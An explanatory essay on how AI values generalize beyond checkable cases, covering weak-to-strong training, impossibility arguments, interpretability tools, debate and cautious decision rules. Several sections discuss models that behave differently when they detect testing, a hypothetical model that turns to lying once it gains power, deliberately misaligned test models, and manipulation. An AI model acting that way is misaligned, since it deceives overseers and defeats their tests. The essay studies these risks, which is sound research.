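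Burns and colleagues found substantial recovery on many standard language tasks. With an added technique that let the student rely on its own confident answers, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5. Recovery was much poorer on the task closest to learning values, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4, because the future model's training text is full of human judgments.

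In *easy-to-hard generalization*, the labels are correct but cover only easy questions. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This would be encouraging for training on leaking pipes and bus routes. But Canavan and colleagues caution that the usual test datasets tend to lack any feature that stands out more than the truth, contain balanced numbers of true and false answers, and include only questions with definite answers. No method they tried worked reliably on their own datasets, which lack these advantages. Plans lack the first advantage, since a plan's polish may stand out much more than its real benefit.

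AI systems now do some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for better ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. In the newer work, described in detail in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark Claude had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

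Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can score them. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. An automated researcher that tries hundreds of methods needs a reliable way to identify the best one.

The stand-in experiments have the same limit by design. To score a student, the experimenters need the right answers, so they choose questions that are hard for the teacher but whose answers they already have, and they withhold those answers from the teacher or the student. A student that had learned "what a well-informed person would conclude" would recover the whole gap, because well-informed people wrote the answer key. So would a student that reported the truth on every checkable question and something else on the rest. These experiments can show that a model doesn't just copy its immediate supervisor,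 but not whether it would still give correct verdicts where the best human judges fail. Selecting a method by its score on such tests doesn't guarantee correct verdicts there either.

The test that Højmark and colleagues used is a partial exception, because it measures what a model's behavior depends on and doesn't need an answer key. In principle, researchers could apply it to the grid plan by teaching two copies of a system opposite things about what raters admire in such plans, then comparing the copies' verdicts. If the verdicts differed, the researchers would have shown that the system was following approval, even without knowing whether the plan was any good. If the verdicts were the same, they could still be wrong.

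## What besides checked verdicts could narrow the choice

Changing what a system believes about its raters yields evidence that isn't a verdict on any case. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no evidence of any kind could show what a language model has really learned, so nobody could ever be sure of its values. He set out what he calls a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

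1. A language model can meet far more prompts and situations than anyone can test.
2. Its network is too complicated to read like an ordinary program, so researchers have to infer which function it has learned from its outputs and internal activity in the situations they have observed.
3. For every aligned function that fits those observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well.
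4. Researchers can therefore never reliably infer that the model has learned the aligned function.

One function in his example is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie for its own ends. No test before that date could distinguish them. The date has passed and no AI held such power, so a model with the second function would now tell the truth forever. The argument still holds, because anyone can write the same function with a later date.

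This is Goodman's riddle applied to a model instead of emeralds. Arvan also draws on Kripke's problem about plus and quus, but he goes further than Goodman or Kripke and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is.

### What the impossibility argument proves

If the argument works, it counts against trusting anything. The record of a thermometer that has always been right fits both "shows the temperature" and "shows the temperature until 2030". An honest bookkeeper's record fits both "never steals" and "never steals until the account holds a million dollars". Yet people rely on thermometers and bookkeepers, and it would be odd to say they never have good grounds for it.

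Arvan's remedy has the same problem. He thinks society can get adequate behavior from AI systems only as it does from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But predicting whether a system will respond to a deterrent in a new situation also means generalizing from observed cases. "Obeys when disobedience is punished" has as many rival hypotheses that fit the same observations as "tells the truth" does. If the existence of such rivals doesn't defeat the case for deterrence, it can't by itself defeat the case for alignment.

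He could reply that people have thousands of years of experience with other people, including people in power, and no such experience with AI. He does point out that no safety test has covered how a language model behaves when it really controls critical infrastructure. This worry is serious, but it comes from having so little evidence, so more evidence could ease it.

The claim about probability doesn't follow either. Suppose we give a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a model will always tell the truth, and 0.1 × 2^(−n) to the hypothesis that it will start lying on day n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The example doesn't justify the 0.9, but it shows that infinitely many lying hypotheses can have a total probability of only 0.1. We couldn't give them all the same positive probability, since infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than 1. As with the counting arguments about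 schemers, we can't get probabilities from the number of functions without a weighting, and Arvan's argument doesn't justify one.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a narrower result about models that can detect a signal correlated with being tested and behave differently when it is present. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that such a model belongs to a class of models that would all pass. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when those signs were present but diverged when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly.

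According to Santos-Grueiro, tests reveal failures and limit how badly a model can behave under the tested conditions, but telling apart the models that pass would take evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

How much such evidence helps depends on a ratio. If E is a piece of evidence, then

odds of V1 against V2 after E = odds before E × P(E | V1) / P(E | V2)

A correct verdict on a plan that raters can follow has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If some other test had a ratio of 4, one result would raise a probability of 50% to 80%, and two independent results would raise it to about 94%, which would be useful even without certainty. But it is hard to know that the ratio is 4, because researchers can estimate it only on models whose values they already know, and the model that judges the grid plan may differ from those.

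### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can watch a model's internal activity while it judges the grid plan, whereas a gemologist can't examine an emerald without digging it up. Researchers can also change that activity and see what happens to the verdict.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this method at its best. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, this test could have shown it.

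In principle, the same method could distinguish V1 from V2. Researchers would use old investment frauds to find one feature that tracks real benefit and another that tracks apparent benefit. Then they would suppress each in turn while the model judged the grid plan. If the verdict depended only on apparent benefit, the system would be following V2, and the researchers could learn this without knowing whether the plan was good. They could also look for a feature that represents whether people can check the model's work. If changing that feature changed the verdict, they would have evidence of a rival that switches, such as V3.

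This is an advantage over training on more verdicts, but the riddle also applies when researchers interpret the features. They can't use the old frauds to distinguish real benefit from what people think in hindsight, so the label "real benefit" could be wrong in the one case that mattered, the grid plan.

Tracing features this way also takes a great deal of human work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a less laborious method that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, into English. The method adapts two copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original.

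Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents that could use the method did better than agents that couldn't, in some cases even without access to the model's training data.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can pass the reconstruction test without being true. A library's shelf mark identifies exactly one book without making any claim about its plot. Similarly, a description only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor. The descriptions' fluency isn't evidence that they are accurate, because developers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalized it for drifting from that style.

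The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A score of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give. The score compares lists of numbers, so a false sentence that led to the right activation would score as well as a true one.

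Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew this and checked their main findings by other methods. In one case, the description of Claude's state at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme.

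Interventions still leave some questions of interpretation open. When studying suspected testing, the researchers made prompts more or less realistic, and the measure moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that it would have moved the same way if the state represented only how artificial the prompt looked, rather than a belief about being tested. Experiments with realistic tests and genuine requests that look artificial could help distinguish these explanations. But no similar experiment could distinguish real benefit from what people would conclude after the fullest possible investigation, because nobody would know which answer was right when the two differed.

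Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities in December 2026 is a fair guide to what interpretability tools can currently support. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results.

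Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the problem better than Arvan, who thinks this line of work gives only an illusion of progress. In their view, researchers have already shown that they can understand some of a model's structure, but it's still uncertain how much. They admit it's quite plausible that researchers can't understand enough for safety.

### Asking about cases where candidates disagree

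If several candidate value functions fit all the checked verdicts, developers can look for cases on which the candidates disagree and have people judge those. This takes much less human effort than checking cases at random. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,024.

Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn published a version of this in 2022 called Diversify and Disambiguate. Their method trains one network with several outputs, or "heads", each of which has to fit the labeled data. It also uses unlabeled cases of the kind the network will later be used on, and penalizes heads for making related predictions on them. A person then labels a few cases on which the heads disagree, and the developers keep the head whose predictions match those labels. In the images that combined a digit with a photograph, for example, one head might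 learn to classify by the digit and another by the photograph. Labels for a few images in which the two conflict would be enough to choose between the heads.

The method can find useful cases that nobody would have thought of. If two candidates treat investment schemes differently, for example, it might select an old fraud for a person to judge, and that single answer would rule out V2. But the candidates it finds depend on what the network can easily learn, so the intended function may not be among them.

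Choosing the questions well could reduce the number of checks people have to make, but it can't narrow the choice among functions that differ only on uncheckable cases.

Asking raters about a case they can't check can be worse than not asking. V1 and V2 give different verdicts on the grid plan, so a method that selects cases where the verdicts differ would send the plan to raters. They would approve it, since it looks good to a careful reader, and their approval would count against V1. Developers would therefore need a reliable way to identify uncheckable cases and keep them away from the raters.

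### Breaking a case into steps people can check

Some methods try to turn a judgment about the whole into judgments about parts. For example, nobody can follow the whole grid plan, but many people can follow one page of it.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. One debater might defend the grid plan while the other says its control software has a fault. When the defender denies this, the critic has to say which part of the software is faulty, then which part of that part. If each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of the text, five exchanges reduce 40,000 pages to less than half a page, which is all the judge has to read.

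The judge doesn't check the rest of the plan. But a debater who lies about any part of it risks an attack on that part, so honesty should be the winning strategy under perfect play. Irving and colleagues showed that an ideal debate could settle far harder problems than a judge could by checking one system's answer directly. Debate expands the problems the judge can settle from the class NP to the class PSPACE, which includes questions about who can force a win in certain long games. In a small experiment by the same group, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

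In *amplification*, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described in the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and use the improved AI as the assistant for harder questions.

Unlike most other evidence, these methods could change which cases are checkable. If people can judge every small step reliably, real and apparent benefit agree at each step, so it no longer matters for those steps whether the system learned V1 or V2. The verdict on the whole plan would then follow from the verdicts on the steps.

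Mistakes add up, though. If a judgment depends on 1,000 steps and people have a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, they get all of them right only about 37% of the time. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more awkward problem, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a bad step, and the judge can't distinguish this from a case where the argument is correct and the opponent dislikes it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate that lets the honest side win without much more computation than its opponent. It depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in judging the steps don't greatly change the answer.

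Value judgments add a further difficulty: someone has to decide what to ask about each part and how to combine the answers. Suppose each of the plan's 1,000 sections would cost a household one dollar a year. If we ask whether each section does serious harm, the answer is always no, and the plan passes even though it costs the household $1,000 a year. Asking for the cost of each section fixes this example, but it's much less clear how to add up small losses of freedom, or how to notice that two rules, each harmless alone, together give one official unchecked power. A rule for combining the parts is itself a value function, and it can have rivals that give the same verdicts on every plan small enough to judge as a whole but differ on larger ones.

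### Values as evidence about other values

People often judge new things without examples to go on. Someone who cares about their children's health and learns that a building material causes lung disease doesn't need a rater to tell them it's bad. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed in 2025 that an AI could learn human values in a similar way, by inferring some of them from others and from the reasons people give.

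Knowing the reasons behind verdicts connects one case to another. A learner that knows why people want a bus route can work out whether a canal or a phone line would serve the same purpose. If it treats every verdict as separate, it has no reason to carry anything over to the next case. These inferences would fail under the rival values that settle cases arbitrarily, as if by coin toss.

The reasons people give also count against V2 as an account of what they want. Raters say a clinic should stay open because old people can't travel thirty miles to see a doctor, not because a careful reader would approve. Developers can also ask them directly about a plan that looks excellent but causes long blackouts, and nearly everyone will say it's bad. People can judge this reliably even though they can't tell whether the actual grid plan fits that description.

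Such an answer does not separate V1 from V2, even though the plan in the question has high apparent benefit and low real benefit. The question mentions the blackouts, so the described plan doesn't look good to a rater who reads it, and a system that predicts approval will also give it a low score. Described cases can therefore show what the raters want without showing that the system has learned it.

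The approach does divide the problem usefully. People can say that long blackouts are bad, and what the control software would do is a question of fact that a capable system may already be able to answer. But people still have to get the system to report that fact and act on it, which brings back the problem of the vault and the reporter.

Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. Šekrst and Geld mention the psychological finding that people's reports about their own thinking may not match the process that governs it. Even an accurate reason contains words such as "harm" and "better off", and someone still has to decide how those words apply to new cases.

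### Specifying how to extend values

Developers could also give a system an explicit method for extending values, instead of hoping that training will supply one. Stuart Armstrong pursues this aim in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026). Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want, had described the underlying worry in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). As a system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes. If its goals keep the definitions they had under the old model, the results could be terrible. For instance, a goal defined by smiles works until the system finds a way to produce smiles without happiness.

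Armstrong contrasts revising a value concept with revising a scientific one. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. An AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because it no longer helps with prediction. The AI has to work out what the concept should cover now, and it can't check by observation whether it did so correctly.

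Under Armstrong's program, the system should first recognize when a case differs from familiar ones in a way that matters to values. It should then select the concepts that bear on the case. Finally, it should reach a decision and repeat the process, with outside feedback, to criticize and improve that decision. Armstrong wants the method to be explicit because a system that knows what people would consider best may not act on it, whereas developers could build an explicit method into its goals.

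Armstrong informally tested the second part on Claude. According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken to Claude as a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude classified the fellow as human. Its answer mentioned the resemblance to the story but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, and says that systems will face misleading descriptions in practice.

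A commenter objected that the people in the story could see the bird, while Claude had only a few words describing it. The test might then show a lack of information rather than judgment. That seems right, though a person with little information can ask for more. Armstrong answered that AI systems still can't describe scenes reliably in general, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He also thinks that current language models lack a human ability he calls strong generalization, but his program doesn't depend on this.

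The same commenter asked how anyone would verify that a system's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong replied that the system's design would ensure this. With a good theory of generalization, he said, developers could test, and to some extent prove, that a system extends values at least as well as any human would. He has not published such a theory, and he declined to share the details of his plan. A proof would also depend on a definition of extending values well, and Armstrong warns that formal definitions tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

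Testing a method of extending values could provide evidence that testing verdicts can't. People have already extended many of their values to new cases, for example when they applied rules about the privacy of letters to telephone calls. Researchers could check whether a method reproduces many such extensions, which would give the method its own track record. But that record would include only extensions that people were able to assess, so, as with verdicts, other methods would fit it equally well and give different results elsewhere.

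Another commenter was more optimistic about existing models, arguing that because they learn from human writing, their values should extend to roughly the same range of situations as human values and become uncertain where humans would. But the commenter also wrote that evolution rewarded people for being *known* as reliable partners, so they usually behave well but sometimes cut corners when they expect nobody to find out. If a model learned this pattern from human writing, imitating people accurately would have given it a rival that switches where checking stops.

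Armstrong expects his program to make AI systems more capable as well as better aligned, because a method for extending values would also help extend ordinary concepts. He would rather this happen while systems are weaker, and he suggests a company whose ethics board owns any dangerous discoveries.

### Whether there is a correct extension

All of this assumes there is an intended extension to find. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, doubts that there is always an objectively correct one. His example is whether people may use pigs for medical experiments. Different ways of refining the same moral concepts might give different answers, and perhaps nothing makes one of them right. Even then, one way of refining them is ours, so we can still care which way an AI uses.

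Carlsmith calls this skill "human-like philosophy". Philosophers compare their judgments about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. People do something similar when they apply a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to understand humans well enough to do this as humans would, and he thinks the main challenge is getting them to do it. That could be harder than getting good work in other fields, because no observation settles an ethical question the way one eventually settles a forecast. People also extend their values in different ways, so someone would have to decide whose way to use.

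If Carlsmith is right, V1 isn't fully fixed by what people mean now, and some uncheckable cases have no right answer until people reflect on them. This weakens the analogy with emeralds but doesn't support V2, because people who learned about the blackouts would reject the grid plan under almost any way of refining their values.

Carlsmith also thinks safety requires much less than a perfect match. An AI might have a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend it in a slightly inhuman way. It would still be safe if it behaved honestly enough in the cases that arise. In the earlier example with twenty uncheckable cases, if only three will ever come up, 2^17 = 131,072 of the 1,048,576 remaining functions are right about all three, and any of them would be good enough.

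But the cases that arise depend partly on the system, because searching for the highest-scoring plan tends to turn up plans that the system's value function overrates. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only as much optimization as the system applies to it. A system that uses honesty as a limit on what it does, without trying to be as honest as possible, applies less optimization to the concept.

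He adds that people can recognize much of the worst behavior without subtle philosophy. Killing people and escaping human control are clearly wrong by any standard a developer might use. He therefore suggests first building systems that avoid obvious misconduct, then using them to help with the finer questions.

Manipulation is an exception, and Carlsmith treats it as one of the hardest cases. An AI that advises people all day will affect what they believe and want. If it is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to tell which of its influence is ordinary persuasion and which is manipulation. They can't put the question off until better systems arrive, because they would be relying on possibly manipulative systems to build them. Manipulation could also change what people endorse after reflection, and then their endorsement would no longer show how they would have extended their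 values on their own.

### Caution when candidates disagree

If several value functions fit the evidence, a system could act only on what they agree about. One version scores each plan by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, then chooses the plan that scores highest. The table adds a plan to the earlier example, a better grid plan that nobody can follow, with b = +9 and a = +7.

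| Plan | V1 | V2 | V3 | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a bus route | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Rebuild the grid | −5 | +8 | +5 | −5 |
| Better grid plan | +9 | +7 | −9 | −9 |

The rule picks the bus route and avoids the blackouts even if no one knows which candidate is right. But it also rejects the better grid plan, which would have a lowest score of +7 and beat the bus route if V3 were not on the list. If the list included every function that fits the checked verdicts, each uncheckable plan would score badly on at least one of them, and the system would never approve any such plan. So this cautious rule is useful only after other evidence, or a judgment about what is plausible, has shortened the list.

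A list can also be too short. Developers might train ten networks on the same verdicts and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If all ten share an inductive bias toward apparent benefit, they will all recommend the original grid plan, so no warning will appear.

The benefit lost through caution depends on what the rejected plans would have done. Suppose that 60 of 100 uncheckable plans would each do 8 units of good and the other 40 would each do 5 units of harm. Rejecting them all gives up a net benefit of 280 units. But if one of the harmful plans would instead do 1,000 units of harm, rejecting them all avoids a net harm of 715 units. The case for caution is therefore strongest where a single mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible.

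A system that is unsure can also stop and ask. Carlsmith expects this to work for many philosophical questions, and Armstrong thinks the ability to recognize when to stop would be useful even without the rest of his program. But new situations come up constantly, and a system that stopped for all of them would be of little use, so it needs a way to identify which differences matter. When a case can't be checked, the people it asks can't reliably answer, but they can decide whether to accept the risk.

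Refusing a plan is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A government that rejects every grid plan it can't understand still has old power stations that will eventually fail, and nobody can reliably predict how thirty years of patching them would affect the country.
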